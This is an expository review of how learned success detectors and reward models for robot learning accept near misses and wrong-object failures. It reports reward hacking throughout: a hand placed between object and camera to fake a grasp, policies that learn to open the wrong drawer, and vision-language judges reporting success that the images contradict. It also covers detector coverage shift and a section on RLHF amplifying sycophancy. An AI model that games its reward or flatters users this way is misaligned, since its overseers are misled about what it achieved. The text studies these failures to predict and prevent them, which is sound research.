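Raising a success detector's threshold normally makes it accept fewer failures but reject more successes. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the counts of both errors. They used a vision-language model, further trained on labelled robot attempts, to select training examples for a policy. The model tended to overestimate success when it answered yes or no, so they accepted an attempt only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8. They compared the two methods on 40 hand-labelled attempts.

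| | Direct answer | Threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 | 10 |
| Successes rejected | 7 | 12 |
| Failures accepted | 8 | 2 |
| Failures rejected | 10 | 16 |

With direct answers, 8 of the 23 accepted attempts (35%) were failures. With the threshold, only 2 of 12 (17%) were failures, but the detector missed more than half of the real successes.

Guo and colleagues could discard half of the successful attempts because most of their attempts were synthetic. A video model, trained to predict the camera images that follow each action, generated 500 attempts per task in each round, so many successes remained. After two rounds, the policy's average success rate on five real tasks had risen from 46.0% to 86.8%. Training only on successful real attempts raised it to 75.2%. They did not train a policy with the direct answers for comparison, so it is unknown how much the threshold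 contributed. The sample of 40 attempts is also small.

### A better robot whose failures are harder to see

The false positives described so far are a problem because a policy may learn to trigger them. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan and colleagues show that a detector can miss a larger share of failures even if its verdicts aren't used in training.

A simulated arm had to leave a 4 cm cube resting on the floor of a tray 2 cm deep, with the gripper no longer holding it. A scripted controller performed each attempt, using settings that the policy drew at random from a probability distribution. The settings included where to put the cube, how far to lower it and whether to let go. In each round, the arm made 100 attempts, and the researchers fitted the distribution to the settings that had worked according to the simulator.

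A vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged each result from a picture taken by a low camera in front of the tray. The researchers only recorded its verdicts. They were most interested in *hovers*, failures in which the gripper still holds the cube more than 6 mm above the tray's floor.

They ran this experiment 20 times, along with one comparison in which the policy never changed and another in which they refitted it to all its attempts, good and bad. The table gives averages over the runs.

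| | No training | Refitted to all attempts | Trained on confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that end in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the detector accepts | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Attempts that end in an accepted hover | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

The last two rows measure different things. If $b$ is the share of attempts that end in a hover and $c$ is the share of hovers that the detector accepts, then the share of attempts that end in an accepted hover is

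$$m = b \times c$$

Without training, 1,592 of 10,000 attempts ended in a hover, and the detector accepted 497 of them. After training on successes, there were 175 hovers, and the detector accepted 86. Accepted hovers per attempt fell by more than four fifths because hovers had become rare, but the share of hovers that the detector accepted rose from 31% to 49% (or 50% if each run counts equally). The rate per attempt matters to someone who wants few undetected bad placements, and the share of hovers accepted matters to an operator who relies on the detector to catch the remaining failures.

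The detector had not changed. When the bottom of the cube is below the rim, the rim can hide the gap under the cube from the low camera. The detector accepted 86% of these low hovers without training and 90% after it, but only 6% and 5% of higher ones. The share of hovers that were low rose from 31% to 52%. Even if the detector's acceptance rates for low and high hovers had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised its overall acceptance rate from 31% to 48%, nearly the whole increase. Guan and colleagues call such a change in the mix of failures *coverage shift*.

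A separate test in 40 scenes confirmed how much the rim matters. The detector accepted 148 of the 160 cases where the arm held the cube below the rim, and none of the 160 where the arm held it above.

Guan and colleagues had missed this before the training experiments, when they checked the detectors on 348 prepared results, each photographed from four directions. They found no type of failure that this detector was likely to accept for this task and camera, because all the prepared hovers were above the rim. Hovering had seemed to be a single type of failure, and the test set included examples of it.

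Training left low hovers partly because of how this controller worked. It used the same height setting whether or not it let go of the cube, so when training on successes favoured low placements, it also lowered the cube in attempts where the gripper stayed closed. Those attempts never disappeared because the researchers had capped the probability of letting go at 98%. The remaining hover rate of 1.8% is close to the 2% that the cap leaves.

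Learning from successes also explains only part of the increase in accepted hovers. Refitting the policy to all its attempts raised the acceptance of hovers by 10.3 percentage points without improving the success rate, and selecting successes added another 8.6. Fitting a new family of distributions by itself changed the heights at which the arm held the cube.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they established the effect in simulation, with a scripted controller, for one combination of detector, task and camera. They also acknowledge that the final version isn't an independent confirmation, because they designed it after seeing earlier results and reused some of the same random seeds. They add that a neural network policy might have no link between the height of its successes and the height of its failures, so the effect could be smaller or absent. Still, the experiment shows that a detector's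 miss rate on one policy's failures need not hold for a better policy.

### When the detector chooses the training data

Guan and colleagues' experiments with training on the attempts that a detector accepted covered eight settings, with two detectors, two tasks and two cameras.

To test whether the pattern of errors matters as well as their number, they shuffled the verdicts in a comparison group. Each round had the same number of accepted successes and accepted failures as before, but these were now selected at random. In one tray setting, the smaller detector often accepted cubes lying on the table behind the tray. After training on its real verdicts, 15.4% of attempts failed this way and 75.8% succeeded. With shuffled verdicts, the figures were 1.2% and 92.8%.

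As with errors in pose estimates, random mistakes do less damage than ones that consistently favour the same wrong behaviour, though the difference was clear in only four of the eight settings and uncertain or negligible in the others. Accuracy figures like those in FailBench can't separate the two kinds of mistake.

The safeguards had mixed results. The stricter threshold that had cut success to 72.8% in one stacking setting improved it in six of the eight settings. Running the same detector on an image from another camera as well, and keeping only attempts that passed both times, improved success in seven. This check helped most in the setting with cubes behind the tray, where it raised success from 75.6% to 94.0%, compared with 89.2% for the stricter threshold. In the remaining setting, it lowered success slightly, from 95.2% to 94.8%.

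With the second view, final success was between 93.8% and 97.4% in every case, close to the 97.0% achieved by training on the simulator's own success check. Each attempt that passed the first view required an extra query. A simulator can produce the second image without extra hardware, but a real robot needs another camera.

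## Learned reward models that accept near misses

The success detector that accepted cubes hovering in a tray could output only yes or no. Other learned reward models score an attempt, track its progress or compare it with another. They remove one cause of the flipped brick, because nobody has to choose a reference point, and a person who watches an arm turn a brick over won't label the result a stack. But they can still accept *near misses*, states that look almost like success but lack something the task requires, such as contact between two objects.

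### A hand that seemed to hold the object

The method behind many of these models comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips of a robot's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the *reward predictor*, assigned a reward to every moment of a clip. If $\hat R_A$ and $\hat R_B$ are the total predicted rewards of clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

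$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R_A - \hat R_B)}}$$

If one clip's total predicted reward is 2 higher than another's, the predicted probability that a person will prefer it is 88%. Training adjusts the network so that it assigns higher probability to the choices people made, while the robot practises on the predicted rewards and supplies new clips. DeepMind (2017), which worked on the project with OpenAI, reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 pieces of feedback.

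OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a blog post about the project, describes a robot trained with the same method that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. To the people comparing clips, this looked like a grasp.

A single image doesn't record how far away things are. A point at sideways position $X$, height $Y$ and distance $Z$ from the camera appears at

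$$(u, v) = \left(\frac{fX}{Z}, \frac{fY}{Z}\right)$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Doubling $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ leaves the pixel unchanged, so a hand can move along the camera's line of sight and still cover the object. Its apparent size changes, but not by much, just as moving a 5 cm cube 2 cm closer to a camera 80 cm away made it look only about one pixel wider.

The flipped brick and the false grasp both earned reward because the reward depended on too little of the three-dimensional scene. The height of one point doesn't show which way up a brick is, nor does one image show whether a hand has reached an object. Changing the reference point in a line of code corrected the brick error, but the grasp error was in the labels, so more comparisons of the same kind would only have reinforced it. OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

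### How current models produce a score

The *RoboReward* model takes an instruction and a video of an attempt, and scores how the attempt ended from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). A score of 4 means the final state misses a single minor requirement.

Most public robot recordings show successes, so the reward model's developers turned successes into failures. They paired videos with different instructions, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot, and they cut videos short without changing the instruction. They also added about 7,300 real attempts, good and bad, from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites test robot policies and score the results.

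The scoring rules are lenient about release. Whether the gripper has let go can count as a minor requirement, so an object held in the right place can score 4. Suppose that a robot's reward is this score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Holding the object then earns 0.75. If letting go succeeds with probability $p$, and a failed release scores 2 (a reward of 0.25), letting go is worthwhile only if

$$p + 0.25(1 - p) > 0.75, \qquad \text{that is, if } p > 0.67$$

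*Robometer* predicts the progress at each frame, whether the task is done, and which of two attempts is better. The comparisons let it learn from failed attempts. Halfway through a smooth demonstration, 50% is a reasonable label for progress, but it is hard to choose a number for a robot that has dropped a cup twice. It is much easier to label that attempt as worse than the smooth one.

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, trained a model that writes out what has changed in the video before it estimates progress, on a scale from −100 to 100. The robot's reward is this estimate, rescaled. For real videos, the training labels come from elapsed time, with some segments played backwards as examples of lost progress. For simulated videos, they come from measured distances:

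$$y = (1 - \beta)\, y_{\text{hand}} + \beta\, y_{\text{goal}}$$

Here $y_{\text{hand}}$ is the distance from the gripper to its contact points on the object, $y_{\text{goal}}$ is the object's distance from its goal, and $\beta$ is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen for each task. A smaller $y$ means more progress.

The model therefore learns partly from a geometric reward. As printed, the formula for that reward has no term for releasing the object. An object held at its goal has $y = 0$, the best possible value. Once the robot lets go and backs away, $y$ increases unless $\beta = 1$.

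### What robots learn from these scores

RoboReward compares three sources of reward for training a real robot arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. Each source scored an attempt only at the end. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Toy onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
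| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with the toy still held above the towel. When the developers asked it to describe the video, its description included the robot placing the toy on the cloth. It also gave 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 to one that opened it.

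On test videos whose scores people had checked, its average error was 0.91 points, compared with 0.67 for RoboReward. This measure counts scores that are too high and too low equally, so it doesn't show how often a model rewards a near miss, for example by giving 5 to a hover that should get 4.

Schroeder and colleagues trained robots on 40 tasks, starting from random behaviour, with a model's score as the only reward. The robots reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks when SOLE-R1 gave the score, on seven with GPT-5, and on five with Gemini.

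To find out why the others failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared each policy's *perceived success*, the highest progress the reward model predicted, with its true success. High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking. When both are low, the model has correctly scored the attempts as failures, but its reward is too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. Policies trained with GPT-5 or the Gemini models failed mainly through reward hacking, while those trained with SOLE-R1 failed mainly because the reward was too flat or noisy.

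They also reviewed 100 recordings by hand and assigned each failure a main error.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Can't determine the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Credits closeness or alignment as progress | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reports success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
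| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The general-purpose models sometimes treated a hidden object as lifted, or a nearby gripper as grasping the object. People made much the same mistake about the robot hand in 2017.

### A reward that rose while success stayed at zero

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated task called Assemble-Nut, in which an arm has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. After each step, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B judged from the video so far whether the task was complete, and its answer was the reward. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose while true success stayed at zero.

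The model's errors on correct demonstrations help explain this. Gumbsch and colleagues cut each demonstration into clips that began at its start and ended at different moments. The model accepted 5.3% of the clips that ended too early but only 0.6% of those that ended after the nut was on the peg, so it was about nine times as likely to reward a clip of an unfinished task as a clip of a finished one.

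Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction and leaves the model unchanged. A second model receives the current instruction, a labelled demonstration, the error rates and some misjudged clips, and proposes a new wording. The program keeps the new wording if it improves

$$\text{share of failures rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of successes accepted}$$

It tries 100 rewrites in each of ten runs and keeps the best instruction. The table gives the results on the tuning clips, which came from three demonstrations per task.

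| Task | Successes accepted, before → after | Failures accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Nut onto peg (Assemble-Nut) | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Can into bin | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Box pulled with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Square nut onto peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

The last row shows how heavily the formula favours rejection. Accepting 26.6 percentage points fewer successes lowers the result by 0.0027, while removing the 1.4% of false acceptances raises it by 0.014.

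Robots learned better with the tuned instructions. On four tasks from the same simulated benchmark as Assemble-Nut, success rose by up to 40%, and on one of them, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, it came close to the level reached with the true reward. In these tests the model evaluated only the end of each episode. A real arm putting a lid on a pot also did about as well as with the true reward. But that "true" reward was itself geometric. It checked whether the end of the arm was within a few centimetres of a set position, so it could have accepted a crooked lid.

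The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because the clips show only correct executions that stop early. The clips don't include a nut lying beside the peg or anything else a robot might try during training.

Some tuned instructions also fit the model's errors better than the task. One instruction for closing a box requires the gripper to have lifted the box off the table, with a green dot visible on top. Robots trained with it did about as well as those trained with the other wordings, but Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned instruction might stop working if the visual conditions changed.

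### Which facts the models miss

Some learned reward models also reward outcomes that are only partly right. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that poured nuts from a cup towards a plate and spilled some outside it. Two of the three reward models tested kept increasing the reward during the spill.

The table sorts such near misses by the fact that separates them from success.

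| Fact | Near miss | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Toy held above the towel | A view from the side |
| Contact | Hand in front of the object | A second view, or a touch sensor |
| Release | Can still in the gripper on its way to the bin | Force on the fingers |
| Alignment | Nuts landing beside the plate | A close view of the target |
| Identity | Right movement, wrong object | A check against the instruction |

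One near miss can involve several of these facts. The toy above the towel is too high, isn't touching the towel, and is still in the gripper. A wrong-object failure is different because every position and contact can be correct, so measuring them more precisely doesn't reveal it.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots, labeled to show which conditions held at each moment. In some failed attempts, the robot only made the motions of the task, such as wiping with an empty gripper. In others, it used the wrong object or destination. Robometer and GPT-6.1 Sol each gave few of these failures a score as high as the median final score of completed attempts, while three other models each did so for at least half.

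Wrong placements were especially hard to detect. The general-purpose models often lowered their progress estimates when a robot dropped an object, but rarely when it set the object down in the wrong place, probably because a smooth placement looks like progress unless the model checks the destination. Models made for robotics did better, and Robometer was among the best, but none lowered its estimate after more than half of the wrong placements.

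Many scores also increase simply because time passes. A common test measures how well a model's scores follow the order of frames in successful videos. A program that ignores the video and reports the elapsed time gets a perfect 1.000 on this test. RoboReward gets 0.807, yet it was the worst of the specialised models at detecting lost progress.

Hiding the decisive camera view lowered the accuracy of nearly every model, and none could signal that the evidence was insufficient. Adding cameras improved SOLE-R1 and several other models.

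In the survey, however, these models' final scores were often good enough to choose between whole attempts. When RoboReward, Robometer or GPT-6.1 Sol ranked the attempts, the top tenth contained about twice the average share of fully completed ones. A model whose moment-by-moment rewards are poor can therefore still help someone select recordings for training.

The survey also complicates Schroeder and colleagues' results. Agreement between final scores and actual completion was 0.70 for GPT-6.1 Sol and only 0.20 for SOLE-R1, where 1 is perfect agreement. General-purpose models have improved since GPT-5, but the two studies also measure different things. Liang and colleagues scored recordings, while Schroeder and colleagues trained robots, which could learn to exploit a model's mistakes. A model that ranks recordings well may still be exploited in training.

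### Training on failures

One proposed fix is to train reward models on many more failures. RoboReward tested the effect of its artificial failures by leaving them out of training. The average error of its smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points, even though the training data still included the real failures from RoboArena. The error hardly changed on RoboArena's own attempts. Real failures from one kind of robot were evidently not enough for other robots and scenes.

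Schroeder and colleagues made failures by inserting random actions into simulated demonstrations. When these failures were left out of training, reward hacking increased substantially, even though the training still included videos played partly backwards. Reversed videos are a poor substitute for actual failures because a grasp played backwards shows the gripper gently lowering the object and letting go, rather than the object slipping out and falling.

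Tian and colleagues also want more artificial failures, to supplement real ones. They argue that laboratories should keep and publish the real failures they now discard. They compared three reward models, including Robo-Dopamine, with the preferences of RoboArena's evaluators. The models agreed with the evaluators on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking and placing objects, and on 52% to 62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%.

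These figures show that the models often rank attempts wrongly, but not whether they do so by overrating the worse attempt or underrating the better one. The evidence that they overrate failures is limited to a few examples, such as the spilled nuts.

Tian and colleagues then gave GPT-5 examples of failure along with its instructions. Written descriptions of common failures barely helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Videos and text weren't enough for pouring and tool use, but adding a reward for each moment of the failed attempt improved accuracy on these tasks by about 10%.

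To obtain these moment-by-moment rewards, the researchers had the model score each pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had. The experiment is encouraging, but the examples showed failures of the same tasks that the model then judged, and the researchers didn't retrain the model, so it doesn't show how well training on failures would carry over to new tasks.

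Tian and colleagues also answer several objections. General-purpose models have already seen accidents and failures on the web, but few of those examples show robots or include a person's judgment of how bad the behaviour was. A model could report its uncertainty instead, but without examples of failure, it is hard to calibrate how often the model wrongly accepts failures. Formal rules could replace learned scores, but people have struggled to write them for the full variety of real tasks.

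The objection that cameras miss important information is harder to dismiss. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge these attempts accurately without sensing forces or touch. But RoboArena's evaluators run the robots themselves, so they may have seen more than the cameras recorded. People who had only the camera's view mistook the false grasp of 2017 for a real one, and labelling more clips from that view wouldn't have helped.

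Training on failure data can also improve one ability and leave others weak. In Liang and colleagues' single-camera tests, VLAC-Cut, which was trained on recordings with failures, setbacks and recoveries, detected lost progress better overall than any other specialised model. But it seldom detected when a robot undid something it had already achieved, and it gave at least half of the deceptive failures a score typical of success. Liang and colleagues suggest labelling failures by cause, so that a model learns to recognise a wrong destination as well as a fall.

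## Predicting and removing exploitation of a learned reward

A robot that opens the wrong drawer reaches, grips and pulls just as it should, so a reward model that recognises the motion may score the attempt as a success. *Robometer* describes an early case, in which a robot trained on RoboReward's scores often dropped corn into various parts of a dish rack instead of into the pot. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found that such wrong-object failures can become more common while the success rate also rises, so training appears to be working. (This is a different group from the one behind HIL-SERL.)

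### More successes and more wrong drawers

The simulated robot's instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. In most of the other failures, the robot made little progress with either drawer.

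The policy had learned from demonstrations before the experiment. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts, with one reward at the end of each attempt. The reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability that the task was done, based on eight camera frames. Luo and colleagues also trained with RoboReward's score and with the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They took the true outcomes of 512 test attempts from the simulator. The table shows changes in percentage points from starting rates of 17.2% for success and 14.1% for wrong-object failures.

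| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last figure has a margin of 3.6 points, so it is consistent with no change. Both outcomes increased in all five Robometer runs and in three more runs on another machine. In about half of the additional successes across these eight runs, the robot also opened the upper drawer.

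Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real arm with a cabinet of the same dimensions, using 120 trials per reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% of trials before training to 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the simulator's measure. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so it is fairly clear that training on Robometer led to more of these failures, though how many more is uncertain.

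### Why the usual checks passed

Researchers usually check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that the success rate rises during training. A common measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was .850 overall but .539, barely better than guessing, when the only failures included were wrong-object failures.

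The overall figure is a weighted average of two AUROCs, $A_W$ between successes and wrong-object failures and $A_N$ between successes and other failures. If $q$ is the share of all failures that are wrong-object ones, then

$$A_{\text{overall}} = q\,A_W + (1-q)\,A_N$$

There were 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so $q = 72/424 = 0.17$. The AUROC was .539 against wrong-object failures and .914 against the others, so the overall AUROC was $0.17 \times .539 + 0.83 \times .914 = .850$. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would have been about .76.

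Robometer's scores depended little on which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues rescored stored attempts with the instruction "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged .75 and those that opened the top drawer averaged .60. With "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt scored below .02. They also tried subtracting the score for the wrong drawer's instruction from the score for the right drawer's instruction, but the difference ranked most wrong-object failures above successes.

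### The exponential-tilt rule

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, and a simple model shows by how much. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the starting policy produces attempt $\tau$, and $r(\tau)$ its reward. Suppose that training finds the probabilities $\pi(\tau)$ that maximise

$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\, r(\tau) \;-\; \frac{1}{k} \sum_\tau \pi(\tau) \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

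The second sum is the KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and $k$, the *tilt strength*, is larger when the penalty is weaker. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to each $\pi(\tau)$ has to equal the same constant $c$:

$$r(\tau) - \frac{1}{k}\left(\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} + 1\right) = c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{k\,r(\tau)}$$

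Training therefore multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With the drawer figures and a tilt strength of 2:

| Outcome | Starting share | Mean reward | $e^{2r}$ | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | .172 | .64 | 3.60 | .619 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | .141 | .61 | 3.39 | .478 | 23% |
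| Other failure | .687 | .18 | 1.43 | .985 | 47% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both grow at the expense of the other failures, although successes have the higher mean reward. If $r_c$ is the reward of outcome $c$, $p_k(c)$ its share and $\bar r_k$ the average reward at tilt strength $k$, then

$$\frac{d \log p_k(c)}{dk} = r_c - \bar r_k$$

An outcome therefore becomes more common as long as its reward is above the current average. The average reward starts at 0.32, and wrong-object failures earn 0.29 more than that. Flipping the brick also fits this rule, since a flip earned 0.25 per step when most early attempts earned almost nothing.

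Giving each outcome a single reward is a simplification, because attempts with the same outcome get different scores and a strong tilt depends mostly on the highest ones. Luo and colleagues instead reweighted all 512 starting attempts individually, with the tilt strength set to match the rise in reward during training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The underestimate isn't surprising, because training can add behaviour that the starting policy never produced, which reweighting can't do.

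Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the same condition for language models trained on human preferences in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. At least under weak optimisation, training makes a model agree with a user's false belief more often if answers that agree earn more reward on average than answers that correct the user. They found a similar effect without any training, when a program generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Such selection went badly in the drawer experiments, where Luo and colleagues ranked about 21,000 attempts by Robometer's score and 13 of the top 16 were wrong-object failures.

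Stronger optimisation can eventually reduce success. A second starting policy had 23.0% successes, with a mean reward of .63, and 16.6% wrong-object failures, with a mean reward of .70. In the simplified calculation, its success rate rises to about 45% at a tilt strength of 6. By then the average reward across all attempts has passed .63, so the success rate starts to fall. At a tilt strength of 20, it is about 25%, and wrong-object failures make up the other 75%. Luo and colleagues observed a similar decline when training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random numbers that set the policy's movements. In one such run, successes fell from 12 to 4 of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

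### A check before training

The rule uses only the starting policy's attempts, so it can warn of a problem before any training. Luo and colleagues turn it into four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

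A failure competes with the attempts it could replace as the policy changes. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so the comparison is with the overall average. In a second task, the policy had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. Half of its demonstrations stacked the decoy, and it had learned to choose a cube mainly by position. A wrong stack therefore replaces a correct one, so the comparison is with successes.

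Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two starting positions, whichever cube the robot stacked. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted the results of three setups. In the first two, the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, and they predicted more wrong stacks if the decoy was in the favoured position and none if the target was. The third setup had the target in the less favoured position and used both near-red and blue decoys. They predicted no increase there, because Robometer distinguished blue from red well enough that the target's position scored higher when averaged over both decoys. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the setup with the near-red decoy in the favoured position and disappeared in the other two.

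The table gives all nine studies. "Comparison" is the average score of the attempts that wrong-object failures compete with.

| Task | Reward | Wrong-object score | Comparison | Predicted increase | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | .61 | .32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer | RoboReward | .95 | .79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer | Robometer's published training recipe | .70 | .63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
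| Drawer, second starting policy | Robometer | .70 | .34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer | Re-rendered Robometer | .19 | .27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in favoured position | Robometer | .67 | .55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in favoured position | Robometer | .52 | .73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, two decoy colours | Robometer | about .45 | .67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, decoy in favoured position | Re-rendered Robometer | .01 | .55 | No | 20% → 0% |

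The one small increase that the check did not predict, from 14% to 16%, was no larger than the increase when the simulator's measure was the reward. Luo and colleagues made seven of the nine predictions before training and two after training, both for Robometer on the two drawer policies.

The check has a good record, nine out of nine, but the studies cover only two tasks, and four of the studies share a starting policy. The result also depends on choosing the right comparison. Wrong stacks had scored above the overall average of about .3 in both stacking setups where they disappeared under the ordinary Robometer reward, so comparing them with that average would have given a false alarm. The check also covers only failures that somebody has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces, so it cannot reveal that flipping a brick would earn reward if the robot has never tipped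 one over.

The check needs 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video. On the videos of the starting policy's 120 real trials, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of .59, compared with .10 over all trials, so the check would have flagged Robometer there too. Training more gently doesn't fix a flagged reward. Wrong-object failures increased steadily as Robometer's policies moved away from the starting one, so stopping earlier reduces successes as well as these failures.

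### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues remove the score the robot earns by moving objects the instruction doesn't name. After each attempt, their program restores the simulator's stored state for each of the eight frames. It moves the unnamed objects back to where they started, leaves the robot and the named objects as they were in that frame, and renders the frame again. Robometer then scores the new frames with the original instruction. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its starting position and the middle one still closed.

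With this *re-rendered reward*, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, similar to the results with the simulator's own measure. In the stacking setup that had gone wrong, incorrect stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from moving things back.

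A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had also nudged another drawer, so the rule removed the reward from nearly every success. After training with this rule, successes fell from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts. Re-rendering removes these nudges from the picture, so the robot still gets the reward for opening the middle drawer.

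Re-rendering wouldn't have prevented the robot from flipping the brick instead of stacking it. The instruction names the red brick, so the program would leave it upside down in the picture, and the reward model would still have to recognise that it wasn't stacked. The method could also produce impossible scenes if the program moved an unnamed object that a named one was resting on.

### Which remedies carry over from geometric rewards

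The remedies for faulty geometric rewards have counterparts for learned ones, but researchers have tested them unevenly.

| Remedy | Tested in training with learned rewards | Needs object poses |
|---|---|---|
| Added conditions | Yes | Depends on the condition |
| Persistence | No clear test | No |
| Extra views | Yes, for selecting training data | No |
| Known failures as tests | Yes, before training and as extra training data | No, if people label them |
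| Simulator state as a cross-check | Yes | Yes |

Extra geometric conditions can be too strict, which is why the rule about moved objects failed. A trained condition worked better. Luo and colleagues fitted a small success classifier to 384 drawer attempts labelled from simulator state and multiplied its output by Robometer's score. From the second starting policy, success rose by 15.5 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. The classifier alone did just as well, so Robometer contributed nothing measurable. Once trained, the classifier needs only camera features, but someone still has to label its training examples, and it is specific to one task.

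Another approach is to check each step of a task separately. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to divide tasks into steps and write a geometric shaping reward for each. The robot moved on to the next step's reward when either a rule based on simulator positions or a vision-language model confirmed that the current step was complete. Across 75 simulated tasks, average success was 58.8% with the rules and 49.0% with the vision-language model. It did better than the rules on cloth and similar materials (31.5% against 27.0%) and on fluids (51.9% against 39.5%), where completion is hard to define by position. Learned progress scores alone gave at most 11.8%, but this comparison is uneven because RoboStep's shaping rewards still used simulator positions. Those positions are usually unavailable in a real scene, so the researchers trained in simulated copies of real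 scenes and used the vision-language model to track the steps on the real robot. The real robot averaged 25.0% success on four tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also added random errors to the step checks. When the checks accepted 30% of incomplete steps, success fell from 94.0% to 21.8%. When they rejected 30% of completed steps, it fell only to 66.0%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic grading in language-model training, gives a formula that would treat these two cases alike. If a checker wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of failures and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of successes, and its errors depend on nothing else, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

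$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

The value is 0.7 in both cases. The formula assumes a single verdict on a finished answer, but in RoboStep the program checks again after a rejection, so a wrong rejection only delays the robot, while a wrong acceptance moves it to the next step too early. Wrong-object failures violate the formula's other assumption, because Robometer's errors were biased toward one kind of failure.

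Some hand-written checks on real robots require a condition to hold for a short time. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a pick counts only if the hand stays high enough and the gripper stays closed for five steps in a row, about a sixth of a second.

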